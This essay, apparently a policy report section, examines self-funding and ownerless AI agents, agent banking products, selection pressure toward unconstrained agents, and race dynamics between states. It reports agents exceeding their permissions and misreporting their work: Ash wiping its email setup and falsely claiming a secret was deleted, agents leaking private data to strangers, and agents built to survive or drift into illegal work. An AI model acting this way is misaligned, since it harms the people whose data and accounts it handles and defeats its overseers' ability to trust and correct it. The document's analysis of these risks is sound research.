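The shared wallet is the safest of the three, because the developer can empty it and leave the agents unable to pay their bills, and a court can order him to do so. A taxed agent keeps its private wallet, so its developer may no longer be able to stop it, even though he receives part of its income. He may still prefer this because platforms suspend accounts and change their rules. Qu and colleagues argue that more independent agents are less exposed to such disruption and may therefore earn more in the long run. Taxed agents can also keep working if someone freezes the developer's own accounts.

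The tax may not last, though. An agent that pays half of its surplus needs 42 weeks to save for a copy, while one that pays nothing needs 21. If some copies stop paying, because of a bug or a change they made to their own code, they will multiply faster than the rest. After enough generations most of the agents would pay no tax, even if none of them meant to cheat. The developer would then have agents with independent wallets, the arrangement he had least reason to choose.

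Some developers may make their agents independent from the start. Qu and colleagues compare them with the creators of Bitcoin, the World Wide Web and GNU, a free operating system, who released their work as experiments rather than for profit. An anonymous developer who takes no income from his agents is also harder to trace, because no payments lead to him.

### Conway and the Automaton

On 17 February 2026 Sigil Wen, a developer, announced on X that he had built the first AI that pays for its own upkeep, improves itself and copies itself with no person involved. He called this Web 4.0. EtherWorld's *Vitalik Pushes Back on “Sovereign AI” as Web4 Essay Sparks Debate* reports that he also described it as the birth of superintelligent life.

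The products he had released were more modest. The Automaton is an open-source template for an agent that checks its wallet along with its list of tasks, spends less when the balance is low and stops when it reaches zero. Conway Cloud is a marketplace advertised as selling servers and model access to such agents without an account or an identity check. Payment is in stablecoins (digital coins whose makers aim to keep them at a fixed value, usually a dollar). Christopher writes that the parts, including wallets for agents and a way for software to make payments, already existed, and that Conway's contribution was to combine them around the rule that an agent must earn money or stop running. He adds that Conway Cloud had not yet been shown to work at any meaningful scale.

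Christopher finds the rule somewhat concerning because it makes survival the design goal, and AI models have already gone to some lengths to avoid being turned off. Xu writes that machines have no drive of their own to survive and that someone outside has to specify their goals. That may be less reassuring when builders follow this rule and specify survival as the goal.

Two days after the announcement, Wen gave an interview, which TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026) summarizes. He said thousands of automatons were running, deciding for themselves when to upgrade, and trying to make money on prediction markets and by selling software. He also said he was loading server credits $1,000 at a time, that the agents used them up within minutes, and that he had maxed out his personal credit cards.

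These claims are at least consistent with each other, since 3,000 agents at a dollar an hour would spend $1,000 every 20 minutes. But Wen was paying for these agents, which made him their patron at that point, and a more generous one than most. He gave no earnings figures, and said that agents with a profitable strategy keep quiet about it, as human traders do. That may be true, but outsiders couldn't tell such agents from ones that earned nothing.

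Wen also argues that it is safer to build such agents in the open. He says that somebody will build them anyway, that they could waste their users' money or exploit platforms on a large scale, and that it is better for this to happen where a community can watch than in secret. The argument has some merit, because agents that fail while they are still weak and have little money do little harm, and everyone can learn from the failure if it is public, not just the project's owner.

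People can watch an agent without being able to stop it. Anyone can copy an open template, including people who don't want their agents watched, and an agent that edits its own code soon differs from the version the community has read. If profitable agents hide how they earn their money, as Wen's remark implies they might, outsiders can't see what they would most want to check.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, objected on other grounds. He thinks it is a mistake to build agents that "lengthen the feedback loop between humans and AI", and that Ethereum should provide guardrails for AI instead of a launchpad. Nader Dabit, a well-known figure in crypto, replied that most progress there has come from people who shipped something weird before anyone understood why it mattered. Christopher wants more such experiments, but in controlled settings. This seems right, because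 a controlled experiment with play money would teach the community most of what Wen says he wants it to learn.

### Spore.fun

Spore.fun, which launched in 2024, had already gone further than Conway by having its agents produce successors. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) describes agents that have their own wallets and social-media accounts, issue crypto tokens to pay their costs, and breed new agents. The agents run in trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a computer chip where an agent can generate a secret key that nobody else can read, including the person who deployed the agent.

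A field study that Hu and Fangting cite found that some of the agents survived market pressure and others went extinct. Some exploited quirks of the platforms they used, and the agents' descendants began to behave differently from one another. The agents' ideologies also diverged, apparently just from exposure to social media. This is evidence that the agents existed, spent money and produced successors, but it is much more doubtful that they were economically independent.

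Their money came from people who bought the tokens. This counts as revenue in the break-even formula, but it is closer to the speculation that enriched Truth Terminal than to pay for work, and it lasts only as long as new buyers keep coming. Qu and colleagues say that most such agents rely on one source of income, usually memecoins, and that a change in platform policy can end it. They also class Truth Terminal as a partial form of self-sovereign agent, which overstates its independence because its developer approved its posts.

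### When the owner dies

An agent that pays its own bills may keep running after nobody is left to take responsibility for it. Hu and Fangting ask what happens if the owner dies, loses the keys that control the agent, or belongs to an online collective whose members have drifted away. The blockchain doesn't register any of these events, so the agent keeps trading and making payments, but nobody checks or corrects its behavior. Over time, the market favors whatever behavior brings in money, whether or not the owner would have approved.

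They call such an agent feral, after domestic animals that establish populations in the wild. The comparison is useful because feral animals do harm through normal behavior. Free-ranging cats, for example, kill billions of birds a year in the United States just by hunting. If a feral agent runs out of money, anyone can restart it, even decades later, by topping up its wallet. At a running cost of a dollar an hour, a stranger could afford to do this out of curiosity.

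Much of the paper is speculative design, fiction that tries out a future policy to find its faults. Its centrepiece is ERC-42424, an invented Ethereum standard dated 20 February 2035, which requires every agent to have a human owner and a named heir. When a registry confirms that the owner has died, the heir has a limited time to claim the agent. If the heir doesn't, verified humans vote on a new steward, and if too few vote, the agent passes to a common pool.

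Hu and Fangting then look for ways to abuse their own rule. Criminals could bribe the witnesses who certify deaths and so steal a living person's agents. Worse, someone who stood to gain valuable agents would have a reason to kill their owner. In the last scenario, an agent hires people to pass identity checks on its behalf, creates a fictitious human owner and inherits itself. Both the rule and the attacks are hypothetical, and the attacks were worked out in dialogue with language models, so they are little evidence of how likely such abuse is. But the attacks do identify a real weakness in any law that requires each agent to have a human owner, which is that it gives agents and criminals a reason to fake one.

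The claim that these agents have "no kill switch" is partly sound, but it is an exaggeration for most agents today. A smart contract keeps running after its author dies, but a large AI model runs on computers that somebody has to own, power and repair. Hu and Fangting point to decentralized networks that sell access to models by contract, though they also accept that websites could delist a feral agent and that stablecoin issuers could freeze its money. An ownerless agent could still cause trouble even if it can't run forever. With $50,000 in its wallet, it could run for more than five years, and the companies that sold it services in that time would be helping it simply because they didn't know its owner had died.

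### Can an agent earn enough?

Every scheme in this section works only if agents can earn money. In April 2026 Qu and colleagues wrote that there was only limited evidence that agents could support themselves for long periods. They relied partly on the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) created to test agents on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges compare the agent's work with a professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best agent in the original paper succeeded on 2.5% of projects.

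That figure is out of date. Less than a year later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5, more than six times the earlier figure. Newer models have come out since, so the current record may be higher.

The index can also be used to roughly compare revenue with cost. The benchmark's results page, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, gives an average project value of $632.60. Multiplying this by the success rate gives the expected revenue per attempt, if the client pays only for acceptable work and the agent succeeds equally often on cheap and expensive projects.

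| Model | Success rate | Expected revenue per attempt | Spending limit per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | $100 | $150 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $53 | $50 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $40 | $50 |

The evaluators set the limits high enough that agents would not reach them on too many projects, so actual costs were lower. On paper, the best agents may already be close to breaking even on this kind of work. An agent that succeeded 2.5% of the time earned only about $16 per attempt, too little to come close.

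A real freelance business would do worse. A few large projects raise the average, but half of all the projects are worth $200 or less. At $200, Fable 5's expected revenue falls to $32 per attempt. The calculation also assumes that the agent gets every job it wants, pays no commission to the platform and isn't hurt by bad reviews, although it would disappoint about five clients out of six. A real business would also have to deal with clients, and the index leaves out projects that require direct contact with them.

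An agent could do better by accepting only jobs it is good at and delivering only good work, but it would have to know which work is good. The Center for AI Safety found that agents tend to overrate their own work. Its automated judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.25%. An agent that relied on such a judge would mistake a lot of bad work for good and deliver it.

Longer jobs remain difficult too. Qu and colleagues explain that small early mistakes build up because an agent bases each step on its own previous output. Agents are getting better at these jobs. According to TechRadar, OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% in March 2026 to 35% in October. But in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work,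 and none met its standard for an employee. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) caution that the projects in the index are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score would not mean that an AI could take over a whole profession. A self-funding agent also has to find its own work.

Qu and colleagues answer that an agent only has to be profitable in some narrow field, not a whole profession, and perhaps only some of the time. They add that falling costs will make more fields profitable. This argument is weak on the price of the work, because when AI gets cheaper for the agent it also gets cheaper for clients, who can do the job themselves with a subscription.

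An agent that sells ordinary AI work has no obvious advantage over its customers, so its margin is likely to shrink even as its abilities improve. Freelance markets already show signs of this. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), a Chinese article on freelance platforms, reports that Upwork told investors AI was hurting contracts of $500 or less, which make up more than half of the projects in the index. Entry-level postings on the site fell by 29.3% in the first half of 2026. Contracts for generative AI and creative production grew by 90% in the first quarter compared with a year earlier, but the average income from each fell by 13%.

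This competition is weakest in illegal work, because a customer who wants phishing messages or large-scale spam can't count on a mainstream AI service to produce them. Qu and colleagues worry that an agent aiming for steady revenue may discover that such work pays far better than honest work, even if its developer never intended it. They think good alignment training would make this less likely but wouldn't rule it out. If profit margins on legal work shrink, a growing share of the agents that support themselves will be ones that broke the law to do it.

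## Companies that sell agents accounts or hand them their own operations

A self-funding agent needs a place to keep its money and sellers who will accept it. During 2026 several established companies began to provide both, mainly for agents that have an owner. These vendors earn, or hope to earn, fees when agents transact. Other companies adopt agents, handing them part of their own work to get it done faster or more cheaply. Vendors and adopters both know they are dealing with an AI, but most would not think of themselves as helping it.

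### What the vendors sell

The crypto exchange Coinbase launched its Agentic Wallets on 11 February 2026. PYMNTS's *Coinbase Debuts Crypto Wallet Infrastructure for AI Agents* quotes the company's complaint that agents were "stuck waiting for human approval at every financial decision point". An agent with one of these wallets can hold stablecoins, send them, trade them for other tokens and pay for online services. Coinbase also gives agents tools to sell their own services to each other.

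The payments run over x402, an open protocol named after an old web status code, 402 ("payment required"). An agent requests something from a server, such as a database entry or an answer from another AI model. The server replies with the code and a price. The agent's wallet signs a payment in USDC, a stablecoin worth a dollar, and the agent repeats its request with the payment attached. The server checks the payment and delivers. The agent never opens an account with the seller, so there is no sign-up step where the seller would ask who is buying.

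By the time of the launch, x402 had handled more than 50 million transactions, according to Coinbase. Their total value was probably small, since 50 million payments of five cents each would total only $2.5 million. Coinbase gives the wallets away and pays the network fees, according to its *FAQ*, but it charges its standard fees when someone buys digital money to fill one. It also runs Base, the wallets' default network, and receives a share of the interest on the reserves behind USDC. It therefore gains if agents hold a lot of USDC, even if it earns nothing from each payment.

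Ant International, the Singapore-based arm of the Chinese payments group Ant, followed in September with a business account that an agent can hold. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026) reports that agents can pay each other as little as $0.000001. The Paypers' *International launches AI-native financial stack* describes the wider range, which has nearly 100 products, including foreign exchange, cash management and credit. Ant presumably wants merchants who buy one product to buy others.

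Anchorage Digital, a federally chartered US crypto bank, launched Agentic Banking in May, which lets agents settle transactions in stablecoins or through ordinary bank transfers and cards. In iProUP's *El CEO de Anchorage anticipa que los agentes de IA necesitarán sus* (2026), chief executive Nathan McCauley argues that agents will need to receive money, keep it and decide later what to spend it on, as well as make payments. The builders of independent agents want the same thing, although Anchorage sells to companies that fund and control their agents.

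Bank of Bots, an American start-up, treats agents, robots and drones as its main customers. It announced what it calls the first loan that an AI agent took out and managed itself. According to The Paypers, the agent applied, signed the agreement with its own cryptographic key, and received USDC in a wallet it controlled. The company had judged the agent's creditworthiness from its record of payments on the blockchain, including how many transactions it had made, how many different parties it had dealt with, and whether it had repaid earlier debts.

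OpenAI is the most cautious of the five. It introduced ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November 2026 with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, for subscribers to its expensive Pro plan in the United States. A user stores a card once and asks the agent to shop. Before the agent buys anything, the user sees the items, the total and the card, and approves the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan. The card network then issues a token, a substitute card number, so neither the agent nor the shop receives the real one. The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments* adds that each approval leaves a record of what the user allowed.

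The five products differ most in whom they identify and in what the principal can restrict:

| Product | Who passes the check | What the principal can limit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coinbase Agentic Wallets | Whoever can read a code sent to an email address | Size of each payment, total per session | Coinbase |
| Ant's Account for Agent | The agent, under a business customer's account | Permissions; the business can step in | PYMNTS |
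| Anchorage's Agentic Banking | The agent, with a record of who authorized it | Spending, through company policies | iProUP |
| Bank of Bots' loan | The agent's human operator | Little, since the agent manages the money and the repayment | The Paypers |
| OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet | The cardholder, again for every purchase | Everything, since each purchase needs approval | OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) |

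### How well the limits hold

Coinbase gives $0.05 per payment and $5 per session as examples of limits, and says that agents cannot change them. A session limit slows an agent's spending but does not cap the total. An agent that costs $168 a week to run, like the one in the previous section, could pay a week's bills in 34 sessions. A principal who wants a firm cap would do better to keep little money in the wallet.

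The sign-in is a bigger weakness. In instructions titled *authenticate wallet*, Coinbase tells agents with access to email that they can sign in to the wallet by themselves. The emailed code then proves only that somebody or something controls a mailbox, and many agents control one. Coinbase screens transfers against American sanctions lists and blocks any it considers high-risk. That should stop payments to known criminals, but an agent whose owner has lost interest in it would not be on any list.

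Bank of Bots did identify a person, but a check on the day of the loan shows only who was responsible on that day. Credit also lets an agent copy itself sooner. The agent in the earlier example had to save for 21 weeks to pay for a copy. If it borrowed the $672 instead, it could start the copy at once, and the two together would repay the loan in under 11 weeks, ignoring interest. The company justifies lending by saying that an agent without credit stops when its wallet is empty, even if it has profitable work waiting. A lender also has a reason to want the agent to keep running until it has repaid the loan, so the lender might object if someone tried to shut it down before then.

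Ant promises to cover all losses when a malicious prompt tricks an agent or the agent misreads an instruction. This gives the business customer less reason to set tight limits or watch the agent closely, but gives Ant more reason to do both. Ant sees the payments of many agents and can recognise a trick it has seen before, so the guarantee may make the system safer overall. But it covers only mistakes that cost the customer money, so nobody could claim for an agent that quietly earned money and spent it on extra servers.

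Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that offers a similar wallet, says that spending limits give agents more freedom, because people will let an agent explore without supervision if they know the most it can spend. This is probably right. Limits reduce how much a single agent can waste, but they also increase the number of agents with money. The second effect may matter more for the threat discussed here, because running an agent costs so little that a limit of a few hundred dollars is no obstacle.

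OpenAI also plans to let users approve purchases in advance, within limits on spending, product type and time, though the first release doesn't include this, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet, allowing AI agents to shop and pay*. It had already discussed such limits in June, when it agreed to connect its agents to Visa's network, as Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) reports. OpenAI takes no cut of the purchases so far, according to Bonk's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026), so money can't be its immediate motive. The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay* reports that OpenAI's previous shopping feature, Instant Checkout, flopped, so success isn't assured.

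Bonk reports that Delta, United and Amazon forbid agents to buy from them. International Business Times' *Banks are closing the door to AI agents* (2026) describes American banks that restrict agents while crypto firms compete with those banks for deposits. An agent needs only one willing vendor, so a refusal by most banks mainly sends it to the others. It does make it harder for an agent to pay someone who only takes bank transfers.

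Companies that want agents as customers are working on an identity check for them called "know your agent". In *Know your agent* (Gordon, 2026), Zhuoqun Bian, who runs Ant's technology arm for businesses, calls it the next compliance challenge for financial firms. Ant International (2026) announced in September that it would develop a common framework with Mastercard and Visa, under which each network would still decide for itself which agents to accept. Such a check could do a lot of good if it tied every agent to a person or company that can stop it. If it only confirms that an agent is the same one as before, it helps merchants and card networks with fraud, but an agent that nobody controls could pass it for years.

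### Hendrycks's argument

Vendors can only sell what adopters will buy. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, gives the best-known argument that they will buy a great deal, whether or not it is wise. He directs the Center for AI Safety, and sets the argument out partly as a story about a possible future. Its premises are roughly these:

1. AI agents keep getting cheaper and more capable, until they do most work at lower cost than people and more reliably.
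2. Companies and states compete, so they hand over whatever work gives them an advantage.
3. Overseers check the agents carefully at first. After months or years without a need for correction, companies drop the checks to save money and set open-ended goals, such as running a whole marketing campaign. To let the agents carry out their plans, companies give them bank accounts, control over other AIs and the power to hire and fire.
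4. Companies and countries that resist lose ground to those that go along.
5. Agents with weaker constraints generally do better than agents with stronger ones, so they spread.

Hendrycks concludes that the most influential agents will be selfish. He means that their behavior helps them spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend it, as a cuckoo's does when it lays its eggs in another bird's nest.

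The fifth premise is the evolutionary part. Natural selection needs three things, which the biologist Richard Lewontin listed: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. AI agents plausibly meet all three. Companies adapt them to different jobs, base new versions on old ones, and copy whatever works for a competitor. Hendrycks also appeals to the Price equation, which describes how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next:

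Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w × Δz) / w̄

Here z is the trait, such as an agent's willingness to break a rule, and w is the number of successors the agent leaves. Their averages are z̄ and w̄. The first term is positive if agents with more of the trait leave more successors. The second term measures changes in the trait between an agent and its successors, and is zero if copying is exact.

If half the agents in a population will break rules, and those agents leave 10% more successors than the rest, their share grows to 52.4% after one round and 91% after 24. If they instead leave 10% fewer successors, because customers leave or regulators shut them down, their share falls to 7% after 24 rounds. The same equation produces both results, so it doesn't support the claim that selfish agents win. That claim depends entirely on whether agents with weak constraints leave more successors.

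Hendrycks thinks an agent that is free to break the law has an advantage because it has more options: it can obey when that is better and cheat when it would get away with it. But this holds only if the agent correctly judges its chances of getting caught, and if customers and authorities can't tell it apart from an honest one. Buyers who could tell would often prefer the honest agent, since an employee who cheats the tax office may also cheat their employer. Selection by people can favor friendliness, as it did with dogs, which after thousands of years of breeding are on the whole much friendlier than wolves. Hendrycks partly anticipates this objection when he writes that AI products spread by being useful, but also by merely appearing useful. The comparison with dog breeding becomes weaker as agents get better at faking usefulness.

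He also accepts that selection depends on competition, and that unprecedented coordination between companies and countries could prevent it. His argument therefore depends on conditions that can be checked against evidence.

### Do companies that hold back lose ground?

Large companies are delegating work to AI agents. McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. By Ant's own count, 89.5% of the merchants who use its payment service had deployed AI agent tools within 12 months. Premise 2 seems to hold, at least for routine work.

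The evidence for premise 4 is much weaker. In the same McKinsey survey, the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37%. If delegation gave a large advantage, that share would probably have risen as more companies delegated.

Flat profits are compatible with heavy competitive pressure. When all the companies in a market cut their costs by the same amount, competition pushes prices down and customers get the benefit. Profits stay where they were, but a company that had refused to cut its costs would now be making a loss. Settling the matter would require comparing adopters with similar companies that held back, over several years, which McKinsey's two percentages can't do. They do make it hard to claim that any company has already fallen far behind by waiting.

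Companies may also delegate because they believe their rivals gain from it. This belief can drive adoption for years even if it is false. It would be enough for the first three premises but not the fourth, because a company that wastes money on agents loses ground to one that doesn't.

Gary Liu, who runs Ant's merchant payment service, told The Business Times that over 90% of the AI used in payments improves tasks merchants already had, such as contesting a customer's refund claim. Agents that do the shopping account for a far smaller share, although he expects it to grow. An AI that drafts a reply to a refund claim has very little control over money. Premise 3 is that AI agents will end up with bank accounts and staff, and a few people have already deliberately tried to give them these.

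### Agents in charge of a shop

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by letting them run businesses, put a version of Claude in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent chose the stock, set the prices, wrote to suppliers and answered customers, while people from Andon Labs filled the shelves for an hourly fee. *Project Vend*, Anthropic's account of the experiment, shows that the business's value fell from $1,000 to less than $800 in about a month.

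The agent lost money through basic mistakes. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and the agent replied that it would keep the request in mind. After someone asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, it stocked up on metal cubes and sold them below cost. It gave a discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. For a time it told people to send payments to an account it had made up.

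Later versions of the agent did better in a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025. Newer models with better tools ran shops in San Francisco, New York and London, and weeks with a loss became rare. But the agent nearly agreed to a forward contract for onions, which American law has banned since 1958, and offered a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. That month, journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* talked another of Andon Labs' vending agents into giving away its stock, including a PlayStation 5, and the agent ended up more than $1,000 in debt.

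In 2026 Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and handed the business to an agent called Luna, with a budget of $100,000 and a company card. Luna advertised for staff, interviewed applicants by telephone and hired two people. Another of the company's agents, Mona, runs a café in Stockholm. The Associated Press reported in May that the café had taken in more than $5,700 since mid-April but had less than $5,000 left of a budget of over $21,000. Much of the money had gone on setup. Mona had also ordered 6,000 napkins for the tiny café, and tinned tomatoes that none of its dishes use.

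Companies do give agents bank cards and the power to hire, as Hendrycks predicted in 2023. He expected competition to force them to, but Andon Labs put an agent in charge of a café to learn what would happen, and it probably benefited from the publicity too. As with Truth Terminal, the AI got its resources because people were curious, well before it could earn enough to support itself. These agents also had a backer willing to cover their losses, whereas an ordinary shopkeeper would have stopped using most of them within a month.

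The shops are weak evidence about the future, because the models improve quickly. The first shop lost about a fifth of its capital, but within a year its successors mostly made a profit on what they sold. If the trend continues, somebody will soon run a chain of shops this way to make money, which would be a real test of premise 4.

### Agents with a mailbox

An agent that runs part of a business also has to deal with requests from strangers. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues tested how agents handle them. In February 2026 they set up OpenClaw agents on rented virtual machines and gave them email accounts, a memory that lasted between conversations, access to a chat server, and unrestricted use of their machines' command lines. Some ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and others on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make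 them misbehave.

It wasn't difficult to get private information from the agents. One researcher, who had no authority over an agent called Ash, complained about a lost email, said that time was running out and asked for a list of recent messages. Ash sent him 124 email records, most of which had nothing to do with him, and then the full text of nine emails. Another agent refused a direct request for a social security number in an email, but when the same person asked for the whole email, the agent sent it with that number, the bank account number and the medical details included.

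In a third case, a researcher asked Ash to keep a secret and then to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. After some discussion, it offered to reset its email setup, asked for confirmation twice, and wiped the setup. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but the email was still on the provider's server, and Ash's owner had to reinstall the mail software by hand.

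The researchers also got two agents to answer each other's messages for about an hour, at their owner's expense. In another test, Ash received a simple request to watch a file. It started two background programs with no condition for stopping and said the job was finished.

Giving an agent an account also gives some control over that account to anyone who can message the agent. An outsider trying to use a company's agent, or another AI trying to get the company's data, may not need to break into anything. Even a company that checks every customer might have an agent that carries out strangers' requests.

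The false reports are more worrying for Hendrycks's third premise. In his story, companies drop their checks after a long period in which nothing needed correction. If agents report success when they have failed, that period may be long because nobody noticed the failures. Even if the reports are honest and overseers find no errors after checking one task on each of 250 working days, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, an agent that does 1,000 tasks a day would make about 12 mistakes a day.

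In their study, Shapira and colleagues looked for examples of failure and didn't estimate how often agents fail. They also ignored OpenClaw's security advice against letting strangers talk to an agent directly. A company with a competent security team would do better, though many small businesses don't have one. Newer models may also be harder to fool.

More reassuringly, the study found that the agents hardly ever used their two ways of acting without prompting, a wake-up every half hour and a scheduler for later tasks. They asked their owners for instructions instead, even when told to work independently. Setting up the email accounts also took a lot of human help. At least at the beginning of 2026, agents with nearly unlimited permission on their own machines did little with it until a person asked them to.

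### Developers and their own models

The companies that build AI models give them far more than any patron, vendor or shopkeeper does. An OpenAI researcher typically spends $2,400 a day on coding agents, which adds up to the equivalent of Andreessen's $50,000 grant in about three weeks. A developer with 1,000 such researchers would give its models $2.4 million worth of compute a day. The models also have access to the company's code and work on the systems that will replace them. These agents don't need their own wallets or passports, because the company already owns nearly everything they might need.

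Developers gain speed in return. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development as of August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the exact figure is not very reliable. Anthropic also sells AI, so it benefits if people believe its models can do research. But even if the true share were half as large, the company would have handed over responsibility very quickly, and it talks about the dangers of AI more than most.

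Competition between developers seems to be a large part of the explanation, and the evidence for Hendrycks's argument is stronger for developers than for ordinary companies. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

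There is a reasonable case for the change. If a careful developer stops while careless ones carry on, the world may get the same technology slightly later from people who are worse at making it safe. But if every developer adopted a policy like this, at most one would pause at any time, because only one can have a significant lead over all the others. In a close race nobody would pause, although a pause would be most valuable then because developers are most tempted to cut corners.

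In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised to match that commitment. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns.

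Anthropic was willing to take the cheap step alone but wanted other companies to join it in the expensive one, as one would expect from a firm that thinks a slowdown is right but fears falling behind its rivals. The administrator in the first section faces much the same problem. A slowdown may also suit companies that are already ahead, but they would give up a great deal of revenue, and a company that only wanted to protect its position could ask for rules that slow down its rivals and exempt its own models.

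Competitive pressure has limits. OpenAI paused some of its training this summer, without an agreement with anyone, after its agents broke into another company's systems. A developer can evidently stop by itself for a few weeks when its own agents have caused a public scandal. Stopping for a year over harm that hasn't happened yet, while rivals keep training, would be much harder. Anthropic once promised to do this, but its change of policy suggests it no longer thinks it could.

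## States that give AI systems authority and infrastructure

Governments face competitive pressure too. They can also give an AI things that no company can sell, such as a say in who wins public contracts or a connection to weapons. They have four main reasons to do so: fear of a rival, savings on administration, military advantage, and some rulers' wish for staff who cannot refuse an order. The evidence is weakest for the last reason, which rests mostly on argument.

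### Fear of falling behind

A government that expects its rival to deploy a powerful system next year has a reason to deploy its own now and to check it less. President Trump made a version of this argument in September 2026, when he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* reports that he had asked AI companies not to slow down, to stay ahead of China. According to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026), he told reporters in November that "whoever wins SI wins". SI, short for "super intelligence", is his administration's name for AI.

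Trump did accept some safeguards on 29 September, when he and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to monitor their models and keep them from getting into other systems in unintended ways. Each would have an internal team check these controls, bring in an outside auditor, and put an independent committee of its board in charge of oversight. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes that nobody can enforce the accord in court, and that the heads of Microsoft and Palantir attended the meeting but didn't sign. The accord names no common auditor or test method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so a company can largely choose who examines it and how.

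By December, the promises had deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to have the internal team and the auditor in place by 31 December, and minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They also "will aim" to have the board committees meet by the end of January. This is modest progress, since outsiders can see whether a company misses a deadline. But the accord covers developers, and a developer could pass every audit and then sell its model to a government agency that gives the model far too many permissions.

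In September, the United States and China also agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents to each other. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks could cover autonomous agents that nobody can control, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. On 10 November, he said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

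Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). In the vaguer Chinese account, reported in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Even Bessent's wording would allow an officer to spend only ten seconds approving an AI's plan. The two countries were still rivals, and three days before the meeting the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries.

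### When restraint holds

A simple game shows why two governments might both rush to give AI systems authority even if both would prefer mutual restraint. Each can hold back, keeping people in charge of AI systems involved in weapons and infrastructure, or rush, giving those systems authority early. In this invented example, a state that rushes alone gains 10 points of advantage and its rival loses 20, while the advantages cancel out if both rush. Each state would lose 1,000 points in a catastrophe, and every state that rushes adds 0.5 percentage points to the chance of one. Each state that rushes therefore lowers both states' expected results by 5 points. In the table, state A's result comes first.

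| | B holds back | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −25, 5 |
| **A rushes** | 5, −25 | −10, −10 |

A does better by rushing whatever B does. Rushing gets A 5 instead of 0 if B holds back, and −10 instead of −25 if B rushes too. The same is true for B, so both rush and end up with −10, although they could both have had 0. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example in game theory of two parties who each act sensibly and both lose.

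The outcome changes if rushing is more dangerous:

| Risk added by each state that rushes | Rush alone | Hold back alone | Both rush | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 5 | −25 | −10 | Both rush |
| 1.5 points | −5 | −35 | −30 | Depends on trust |
| 3 points | −20 | −50 | −60 | Both hold back |

Mutual restraint is stable when

expected damage from one's own rush > gain from rushing alone

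With these numbers, that is true once the added risk exceeds 1 point. Between 1 and 2 points, each state will hold back only if it expects the other to. At 1.5 points, it needs to be more than 50% confident that the other will hold back, and a single alarming intelligence report could set off the race. Above 2 points, holding back is better even if the rival rushes.

Governments act on their own estimates of the risk, which may be far from the true risk. Mint reports that Trump has consistently dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi has stressed human control. Suppose one government puts the added risk at zero and the other puts it at 1.5 points. The first rushes, and the second then rushes too, because its payoff is −30 if it rushes and −35 if it doesn't. So a careless government can lead a more careful one to rush, unless the careful one thinks the danger is very high.

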